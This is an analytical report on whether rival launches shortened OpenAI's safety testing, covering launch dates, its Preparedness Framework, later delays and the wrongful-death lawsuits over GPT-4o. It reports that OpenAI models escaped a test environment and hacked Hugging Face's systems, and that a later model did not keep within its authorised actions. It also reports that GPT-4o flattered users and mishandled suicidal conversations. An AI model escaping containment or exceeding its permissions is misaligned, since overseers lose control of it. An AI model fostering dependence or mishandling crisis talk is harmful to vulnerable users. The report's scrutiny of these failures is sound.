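| Testing did not start correspondingly earlier | The days on which testers expected the final model and actually received it |
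| The testers had less time as a result | The length of the testing, compared with the original plan or with a similar earlier model |

A rival can affect a launch date even if OpenAI never brings it forward, because competition can make leaders unwilling to delay. The sources on GPT-4o said leaders refused to move the launch date, but did not describe an earlier plan to launch later. Testing time can also shrink for reasons unrelated to rivals, for example if training overruns when the company has already promised customers a launch date.

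### Six launches and their nearest rivals

The table sets six OpenAI releases beside a rival's launch or event that came close to them or that reporters linked to them.

| OpenAI release | Rival launch or event | Gap | Evidence that the rival affected OpenAI's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Google I/O, 14 May 2024 | 1 day before | Anonymous sources, whom OpenAI contradicts |
| o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 11 days after | None, because OpenAI had set the date earlier |
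| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 3 days after | The dates alone |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 22 days after | The timing of Sam Altman's announcement |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 2 days after | The dates alone |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 23 days after | Anonymous sources, whom an OpenAI executive partly contradicts |

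Altman made the most direct statement that a rival had changed OpenAI's schedule. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 28 January, Altman called R1 impressive for its price, welcomed the competition and wrote, "we will pull up some releases" (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025). OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, the date on its system card (OpenAI, 2025).

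DeepSeek's R1 does not appear to have hurried o3-mini, because OpenAI had chosen the launch date before R1 came out. Quartz reported that when OpenAI announced o3-mini in December, it planned to launch the model around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after. Simon Willison, a programmer, noted during the announcement that outside safety testing of o3-mini was starting. On 17 January, Altman said that OpenAI had finalised a version and would launch it in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). OpenAI launched it exactly two weeks later.

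These dates also give a rare measure of the time between a model's completion and its launch. If OpenAI released the version that Altman described on 17 January, that time was at least 14 days, twice the week that OpenAI spent on the final tests of GPT-4o. DeepSeek launched R1 during those two weeks, and OpenAI did not visibly shorten them. Altman did not name the releases he meant to bring forward. Deep research, which OpenAI launched on 2 February, may be one of them, but only the timing suggests it.

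The evidence on GPT-4.5 also suggests that OpenAI was not reacting to a rival's launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR had received a checkpoint about a week before GPT-4.5's release, around 20 February. OpenAI may have heard rumours of Anthropic's model, but it was already preparing its own release before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

The dates for o3 are harder to interpret. OpenAI planned in December to release it soon after January, so the mid-April launch was late. In February, Altman said that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. On 4 April, he wrote that OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini "after all", probably in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *BRIEF-OpenAI's Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going To Release O3 And O4-Mini* (2025). Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro ten days before. The reversal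 looks like a response to a rival, and it fits the testers' complaints, because a decision to launch in about two weeks leaves little time to arrange new outside tests.

METR's dates make it less likely that Google's launch prompted OpenAI to have o3 tested. METR dated its o3 report 16 April and said the work had taken three weeks, so it had a checkpoint by 26 March, the day after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. If OpenAI's figure of 15 days is right and means calendar days, METR started by 1 April, still before Altman's post. OpenAI was probably already having o3 tested when Google launched, and may then have chosen the product and the release date in response. Nobody has published the release date OpenAI had planned before 25 March.

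Reporters did describe a change of launch date for GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo. In Fortune, Goldman (2025) described it as an alarm over Google's comeback and fiercer competition from rivals including Anthropic and Meta. According to Sun (2025), OpenAI would delay work on advertising and AI agents to improve ChatGPT. Sun also relayed a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 from later in December to the 9th. The Verge attributed the change to pressure from competitors, in an article that the site techyes copied. OpenAI launched the model on 11 December. If The Verge's sources were right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most 20 days, and probably fewer, because companies seldom release major products between Christmas and New Year.

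*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. The memo surely did not produce the model, since no company develops one in ten days, but OpenAI could have brought forward the release of a model it already had. Altman reportedly redirected teams to speed up development, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some employees reportedly asked for a later release to allow more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a press article reposted by aggregoctt. As reported, their request concerned product quality, not safety tests. No one has published how long testers had with GPT-5.2, so the best-documented change of date can't show whether such changes cut testing.

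### How often launches coincide by chance

Because so many companies now release models, launches often fall close together by chance. A release within a week of a rival's launch is therefore not necessarily a reaction to it.

Suppose OpenAI's rivals launch twelve major models a year, about 30 days apart. The period from a week before each launch to a week after it lasts 15 days. These periods don't overlap, so together they cover 180 of the year's 365 days. A company that chose its launch dates at random would therefore launch within a week of a rival about 49 per cent of the time.

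OpenAI released three of the six models in the table (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5) within a week of the rival listed. Chance alone would produce about three on average (6 × 0.49).

The share of the year that falls close to a rival's launch depends on how the launches are spaced and which ones are counted. If rivals' launches fell at random instead of at even intervals, some spans would overlap, and they would cover about 40 per cent of the year. With 24 evenly spaced launches a year, the spans would cover 360 days, so almost any date would fall close to a rival's launch. Google released a preview of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the day after o3, and counting it would cut the gap between o3 and the nearest rival launch from 22 days to one. Companies also avoid launching on weekends and holidays, which crowds their launches into fewer days.

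A closer match is less likely to be an accident. If rivals hold twelve events a year, a random launch date has a 12 in 365 chance, or 3.3 per cent, of falling the day before one, as GPT-4o's did. But someone who checks six randomly dated launches has a 1 − (353/365)⁶ chance, or about 18 per cent, of finding at least one such match. Timing alone is therefore only moderate evidence, even for GPT-4o.

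The evidence is stronger because Google announces the date of its I/O conference well in advance. OpenAI could choose the day before it on purpose, whereas it would have needed inside information or a good guess to aim for the days around the Claude 3.7 Sonnet launch. OpenAI launched just before the conference, as we would expect if it wanted to take attention from Google.

The advance notice of Google's I/O conference weakens the excuse for a short test. OpenAI could have known weeks ahead that launching before I/O meant launching by 13 May, and planned backwards from that date, whereas a company surprised by a rival's product may have no way to start testing sooner. The single week left for the final tests suggests that the model was ready late or that leaders had set aside too little time. The conference could explain why they did not then postpone the launch.

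Comparing launch dates also cannot rule out a more constant competitive pressure, which the Financial Times's sources blamed for the short tests. If OpenAI's leaders always worry about falling behind, they may set tight schedules for every model, whatever rivals launch that month. In that case the dates would show no pattern.

### Whether the shortest windows fell closest to a rival

If individual launches by rivals had shortened testing, the models OpenAI released closest to those launches should have had the least testing. GPT-4o fits this pattern, with a week of final tests before its launch on the eve of Google's conference. GPT-4.5 also fits. METR had it for seven days, and OpenAI released it three days after a rival's model. METR worked on o3 for at least twice as long, and OpenAI released it 22 days after a Google model.

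GPT-5 does not fit the pattern of shorter testing windows after rivals' launches. OpenAI released it two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 and a month after Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4. It was also a flagship model, so OpenAI had reason to avoid a delay. Yet METR got access four weeks before the release, which miclchen describes as apparently the longest documented access among recent models.

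A defender of the competition theory could argue that OpenAI may have had to launch GPT-5 later than it wanted, which would have given testers unplanned extra days. The Verge's reporter wrote that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity and rivals' announcements. OpenAI also released GPT-5 less than four months after the Financial Times story, so it had a reason to show that it could give outside testers more time. And METR's access is weak evidence about the final-model window, which may have been short even though METR had worked on earlier checkpoints.

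All of this is possible, but the theory is much weaker if it needs a special explanation for its most important case. GPT-4.5 is also weak support, since OpenAI could justify testing it quickly on the grounds that it was less capable than some models the company already sold. The remaining cases are too few to show a pattern.

The number of days between launches may also be a poor measure of pressure, because a company needs time to respond to a rival's product. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, the widest gap in the table, but the evidence that a rival changed the date is better for GPT-5.2 than for any model released in 2025 within three days of a competitor. How far a launch moved from its planned date is a better measure of the response, but outsiders usually learn this only from leaks.

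### The rule on rivals in the 2025 framework

OpenAI put a link between its rivals and its safety rules in writing in April 2025. Under the second Preparedness Framework, it may lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity, if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it sets itself further conditions:

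- It must judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

A reasonable argument for the rule is that OpenAI's refusals do little to stop a would-be attacker who can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, yet they still inconvenience legitimate researchers. But this assumes attackers can switch easily. An unguarded model may be expensive, hard to obtain or unknown to the people who would misuse it, while ChatGPT is familiar to hundreds of millions. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the added risk was meaningful.

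Critics read the rule as permission for OpenAI to lower its safety standards when competitors did. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, not safety, drove the company's decisions, and that the rule was a sign that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone".

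The conditions answer part of this criticism. OpenAI said that it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom, and this could work between two companies with the same rule. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above those of a careless rival, the rival could not cite OpenAI as an excuse to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. But the least careful developer in the world would set the floor for everyone else, and several responsible companies could all lower their safeguards to just above it without breaking their promises.

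A less noticed passage of the framework lets OpenAI consider rivals' models without meeting those conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group can therefore allow for a rival's release in its ordinary review without a public announcement, which the framework requires only if OpenAI formally adjusts its requirements.

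Both passages concern safeguards, and neither allows OpenAI to shorten its testing. Every model the framework covers still has to go through the automated tests. Relying on the rule might even take more testing, because OpenAI would have to establish what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. So the rule is weak evidence that competition shortened testing. It is better evidence against OpenAI's 2024 claim to Fortune that only internal processes determine its releases, since the rule lets a competitor's behaviour change what those processes require.

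The rule was still in force in 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that the world might be less safe if one careful developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections. Both companies had written into their rules that a competitor's conduct could change how cautious they had to be, although Anthropic's argument was about pauses and OpenAI's rule is about safeguards.

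### Releases that OpenAI delayed

OpenAI has postponed launches for safety reasons several times since the Financial Times story, so competition does not always decide its schedule.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight model in years, a week before the planned date. Analytics Insight reported that this was the second postponement and that Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, but could not say how long they would take. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late. The company's preparations included the malicious fine-tuning tests.

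Competition had not eased. In the week OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong one of its own, Kimi K2. A likelier reason for OpenAI's caution is that it cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, whereas it can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI may also have wanted to improve the model's performance during the delay, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the three weeks was spent on safety.

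The US government was behind the next delay. In June 2026, Altman told staff that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first and would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, and was the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The staggered release is evidence of outside control over a launch. It limited how many people could misuse the model at first, but did not by itself give testers more time before the first customers got it.

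Two months later, OpenAI slowed its work on a much stronger model, Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It expanded testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and warned that the release could be delayed. It had already tightened its controls after an accident in July, when OpenAI models other than Astra escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

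OpenAI described the slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also required new monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a later account of Astra's development, OpenAI added that the two-week pause had covered certain training for Astra, and that it had held back some larger runs for future versions for longer.

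OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Nobody has published the original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

At the end of September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI said it was holding the model back to meet its safety standards.

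### Less competition, or more pressure from outside

The evidence suggests that rivals were no less threatening by 2026, so weaker competition does not seem to explain these delays. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios noted that the disagreement could put their releases on different timetables. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay that its closest competitor had publicly declined, when investors were about to compare the two.

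Pressure from outside the industry had grown considerably. By early August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies. Members of Congress were demanding answers, activists were protesting outside one of OpenAI's offices, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to find a way to slow AI if it advanced too fast. The government was also designing a process for reviewing models before release. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the Astra delay.

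OpenAI's staff may have mattered as much as the politicians. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the balance between speed and thoroughness in 2025.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't assume that rivals weakened or criticism grew, is that OpenAI's rules respond to what tests find. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development when a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rules gave OpenAI no reason to stop for the models it launched in 2024 and 2025, but it slowed down for Astra because that model came closer to the Critical threshold than any of them. On this view, the later delays are good evidence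 that OpenAI will act on an alarming result, but weak evidence that it allows enough time to find one.

OpenAI had some freedom in applying the rules, so they do not explain everything. It slowed Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability, without waiting for confirmation, which was more cautious than the wording strictly required. But it continued some Astra training under the new controls. The Hugging Face incident had also exposed a failure of foresight that no threshold had caught. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

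Helen Toner, who resigned from OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting an attempt to remove Altman, told the Inquirer that this failure and a similar one at Anthropic happened because the companies were "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well". Sources for the Financial Times had made a similar criticism about o3 sixteen months earlier. Toner later called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. Freedman was more cautious, telling Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on "market pressures" and partly on how hard it is to verify from the inside that a model behaves as intended.

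## What lawsuits and trial testimony add

Since August 2025, families and state governments have sued OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT, and several of them cite the week OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o. Much of what court papers contain is unproven, though they can seem more authoritative than a newspaper's anonymous sources. An allegation is a claim that a party makes in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, without having to prove it at that stage. A sworn statement comes from a witness under oath, who faces questions from the other side and can be prosecuted for lying, but may still be mistaken. A finding is a judge's or jury's decision on a disputed fact after weighing the evidence.

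Nearly everything in the lawsuits about testing time is allegation. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents claim personal knowledge only about themselves and allege everything else "upon information and belief". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes the same reservation for everything except OpenAI's and Sam Altman's public statements. Lawyers use the phrase for things their clients believe but did not witness, such as what happened inside OpenAI in May 2024.

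### How the claim passed from suit to suit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with GPT-4o. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), their complaint alleged that Altman moved up GPT-4o's release deadline to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

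In their amended complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. They say OpenAI then cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), these complaints also alleged that OpenAI had cut months of testing to a week to launch before Google. Some plaintiffs were relatives of people who had died. Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, had spent weeks believing ChatGPT's assurances that he had made a historic mathematical discovery.

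On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general repeated the allegations about the week of testing, Google and Altman's refusal, and listed inadequate safety testing among the practices that he said broke the state's consumer protection law. Ten days later, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and rushed the model out after "compressing months of safety testing into a single week". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses almost identical words, so the growing number of suits doesn't mean that more people have evidence about the test week.

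Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products. The states also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with insufficient testing, but this general complaint adds no detail about GPT-4o's week of testing. The states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical.

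### Which allegations are new

The Washington Post and Fortune had already published many of the claims in 2024. The table compares their reports with what the plaintiffs' lawyers cite in the Raine, Florida and Carrier complaints.

| Allegation | In the Post or Fortune in 2024? | Source that the lawyers cite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week | Yes, and OpenAI's preparedness representative accepted it for the catastrophic-risk tests | Unnamed "reports" (Raine); none for the figure itself (Florida, Carrier) |
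| OpenAI planned the party before it knew the results | Yes | A July 2024 article in Futurism (Florida); none (Raine, Carrier) |
| Google's event decided the launch date | Yes, from anonymous sources | None |
| OpenAI had planned to launch later in 2024 | No | None |
| Altman overruled staff who asked for more time | No | None |

Florida cites a Futurism article, published just after the Post's report, for a remark that one of the Post's sources had made. The preparedness team's admission that it was "squeezed", the "dismayed" employees and William Saunders's comment about shipping dates also came from the Post. Because the complaints rely on the same sources, they don't independently confirm the Post's story.

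The Raines and Carrier say OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o "later that year", but they cite no schedule, and the planned date could have been in June or in December. Even if they are right, outsiders would still be missing an important fact, the launch date that OpenAI gave up.

The allegation about Altman also differs from the closest press account, in which Fortune's source said Mira Murati refused the safety teams more time. Both accounts could be true if Murati was passing on Altman's decision, but the plaintiffs do not explain in any of the three complaints how they know that he made it. The Raines also sued ten employees, whose identities they said they did not yet know, for actions that included overriding recommendations to delay the launch.

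Lawyers often file a complaint before they have the evidence to support it, and if the case continues, they can demand the other side's documents and question its staff under oath. In a press release about the Raines' suit, Tech Justice Law said the family expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had "quit over it". OpenAI's internal messages and launch schedules from April and May 2024 could support or disprove both claims and the one about Altman.

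Some of the lawyers' claims go further than their sources support. In a passage about GPT-4o, the Carrier complaint quotes a tester "involved in the process" who calls the reduction in testing time "reckless". The quote comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, in which the tester was talking about o3. The lawyers also cite a Bloomberg article from November 2023 to show that Altman had "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches. That article may be evidence of an earlier disagreement, but it was published six months before GPT-4o came out, so it can't explain why Sutskever resigned the day after the launch.

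The Raines' lawyers add that the Preparedness Framework required evaluation by outside auditors and people with postdoctoral expertise "for high-risk systems". OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Medium, so the company could reply that this requirement did not apply. The claim that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week also leaves out the outside red teaming under way since March.

### OpenAI's replies and the state of the cases

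OpenAI's public statements about these suits have mostly concerned how ChatGPT treats people in distress. According to IBTimes UK, the company called Alice Carrier's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the court papers. In response to Florida, it said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care and that it had continued to improve the product's responses in sensitive situations. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that, in a later case, a spokesperson said the woman who died had used a model OpenAI has since discontinued. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026. OpenAI did not address the week of testing, or whether Altman refused to allow more time, in any of these statements.

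| Case | Where it stood |
|---|---|
| Raine, the November 2025 suits and Carrier | Among the California claims against OpenAI, many of which one San Francisco proceeding now covers |
| Florida | A separate case in a Florida court |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Separate cases in eight state courts |

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 of the private suits and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Carrier's lawyers counted at least 18 related cases by June. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

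A ruling in such a case does not always establish what OpenAI did. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that the decision depended on whether a similar state case would settle the same questions. The judge did not have to decide whether the allegations were true.

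Even a final verdict may not settle the testing dispute. The Raines and Carrier both rely partly on strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product no matter how careful it was. A jury could therefore find for either family without deciding how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Testing time matters more to their negligence claims, which depend on whether the company took reasonable care. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

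### What witnesses said under oath

The strongest evidence from court comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over the company's move from a non-profit to a profit-making business. At the trial in spring 2026, several former directors and executives described problems with safety reviews, mostly from before GPT-4o.

According to press reports that Tech Justice Law cites in the Carrier complaint, Helen Toner testified that Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, the panel responsible for checking releases. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, described the release of a GPT-4 version in India without that board's review. She also said that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's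 safety review. Florida's lawyers describe what was probably the same episode, in 2023, when Altman claimed that legal advice had made a review unnecessary and the company's top lawyer did not know where he had got that idea.

This testimony is better evidence than the complaints because named people gave it under oath. It makes the allegation about Altman more plausible, since a chief executive who had avoided safety reviews in 2023 might also have refused more testing time in 2024. But the witnesses described missing reviews, whereas OpenAI tested GPT-4o and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. Murati and Sutskever had also clashed with Altman over his removal in 2023, so they were not neutral.

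None of the testimony quoted in the Florida or Carrier complaints concerns the week OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Both sets of lawyers wrote their complaints after these witnesses had testified, and quoted the trial at length to attack Altman's honesty. They had good reason to include any sworn account of him refusing more time for testing. Murati would have been the best person to ask. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* links to a report of the jury's verdict in Musk's case, but the jury was deciding a dispute over OpenAI's change of purpose, not the testing of GPT-4o.

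### Whether more testing would have prevented the harms

The families allege that GPT-4o flattered users, encouraged them to depend on it and responded dangerously to talk of suicide. The tests that OpenAI compressed into a week covered other dangers, such as loss of human control and help with weapons or cyberattacks. Another month of the same tests would have given OpenAI a better estimate of how much GPT-4o could help someone make a weapon, but would not have shown how it responded to a lonely teenager.

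The persuasion tests came closest to covering the behaviour that the families describe, but they used political topics, and a person can become dependent on a chatbot that mostly agrees with them. Even a perfect repeat of that study would have missed this behaviour.

The Raines have a better argument about red teaming, which is more open-ended. A tester with more time could have spent days playing a user in crisis and might have noticed the model's answers getting worse. In a post on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It wrote that ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its rules.

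Test results support part of this argument. According to the Raines' lawyers, OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 shows that GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one prompt at a time, but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several rounds. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on isolated prompts. Their conclusion overlooks the red teamers, but the gap shows how a model could pass single-prompt tests and still fail in longer conversations.

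The longer conversations may also have contained harder requests, so their length may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times by August 2025, so the version it tested then may have behaved differently from the one it launched. The more revealing test also may not have needed many weeks to run. A team working to a fixed date is less likely to think of such a test and write it before launch, but a slower schedule would not have guaranteed that either.

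#### Choices that testing would not have changed

The Raines also blame OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, introduced on 8 May 2024. Under it, the model was supposed to give people in distress "a space for users to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek help and provide crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers say these instructions replaced a rule of refusing to discuss suicide at all.

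They give two explanations for the change. One is that the rushed launch left too little time to find contradictions in the rules, and the other is that OpenAI deliberately dropped refusals to keep users talking. More time might have helped if the first explanation is right. If the choice was deliberate, testers could have warned about the consequences, but leaders who wanted longer conversations might have kept the rule anyway.

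The Carrier complaint also casts doubt on how strict the old rule was in practice. When Alice asked ChatGPT in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, it suggested a crisis line, therapy and talking to someone she trusted, rather than simply refusing. Her mother's lawyers call that reply appropriate.

#### Problems that arrived after the launch

Alice started using GPT-4o when OpenAI released it in May 2024. Her mother's lawyers say that ChatGPT "continued to reply appropriately" throughout that year, until updates changed its behaviour. They also describe its answer to a message about self-harm in January 2025 as appropriate. By their account, the model worked acceptably for about eight months after the week of testing. They say that OpenAI updated it in November 2024 and January 2025, and several more times between April and July.

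Both families say that the memory feature, which let GPT-4o use personal details from earlier conversations, helped make the model seem like a trusted friend. The Raines allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o with the feature, while Carrier's lawyers date it to September 2024. OpenAI had begun offering memory to paying subscribers before the launch, so testers could have examined it in May 2024. But Carrier's lawyers say that updates in 2025 enhanced the feature, and no test in May 2024 could have covered those later versions.

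The families would have a stronger case about testing if they could show that OpenAI rushed its checks on these updates, but their lawyers' passages on testing concentrate on May 2024. The Preparedness Framework in force at the time was also of limited help to them, since it might not have required new tests for a change in the model's tone.

#### The flattering update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was, in its words, "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. IBTimes UK quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations could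 cause distress.

OpenAI blamed what it measured. Users may like a flattering answer when they first read it, so short-term ratings can reward behaviour that does harm later. Longer catastrophic-risk testing would not have revealed this. The update is therefore evidence that OpenAI needed a different kind of test. A study that followed people over several weeks might have revealed the problem, and it would have needed more time before release.

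Neither death happened while the withdrawn update was in use. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before OpenAI released it, and Alice Carrier died on 2 July, about two months after the company withdrew it. The Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's apology as an admission about GPT-4o in general, but the company was explaining a mistake in one update. The families may still be right that other versions had a milder form of the same fault, but they would need to show this from the conversations and OpenAI's records of each version.

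In an interview at the TED conference on the day Adam died, Altman defended OpenAI's approach of learning to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The April update partly supports him, because OpenAI found the problem and reversed the update within about a week of its release. But this approach depends on people noticing the harm and reporting it in time. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for comfort may not see its agreement as a fault, and the families say that OpenAI had records of the suicidal messages and did not act on them.
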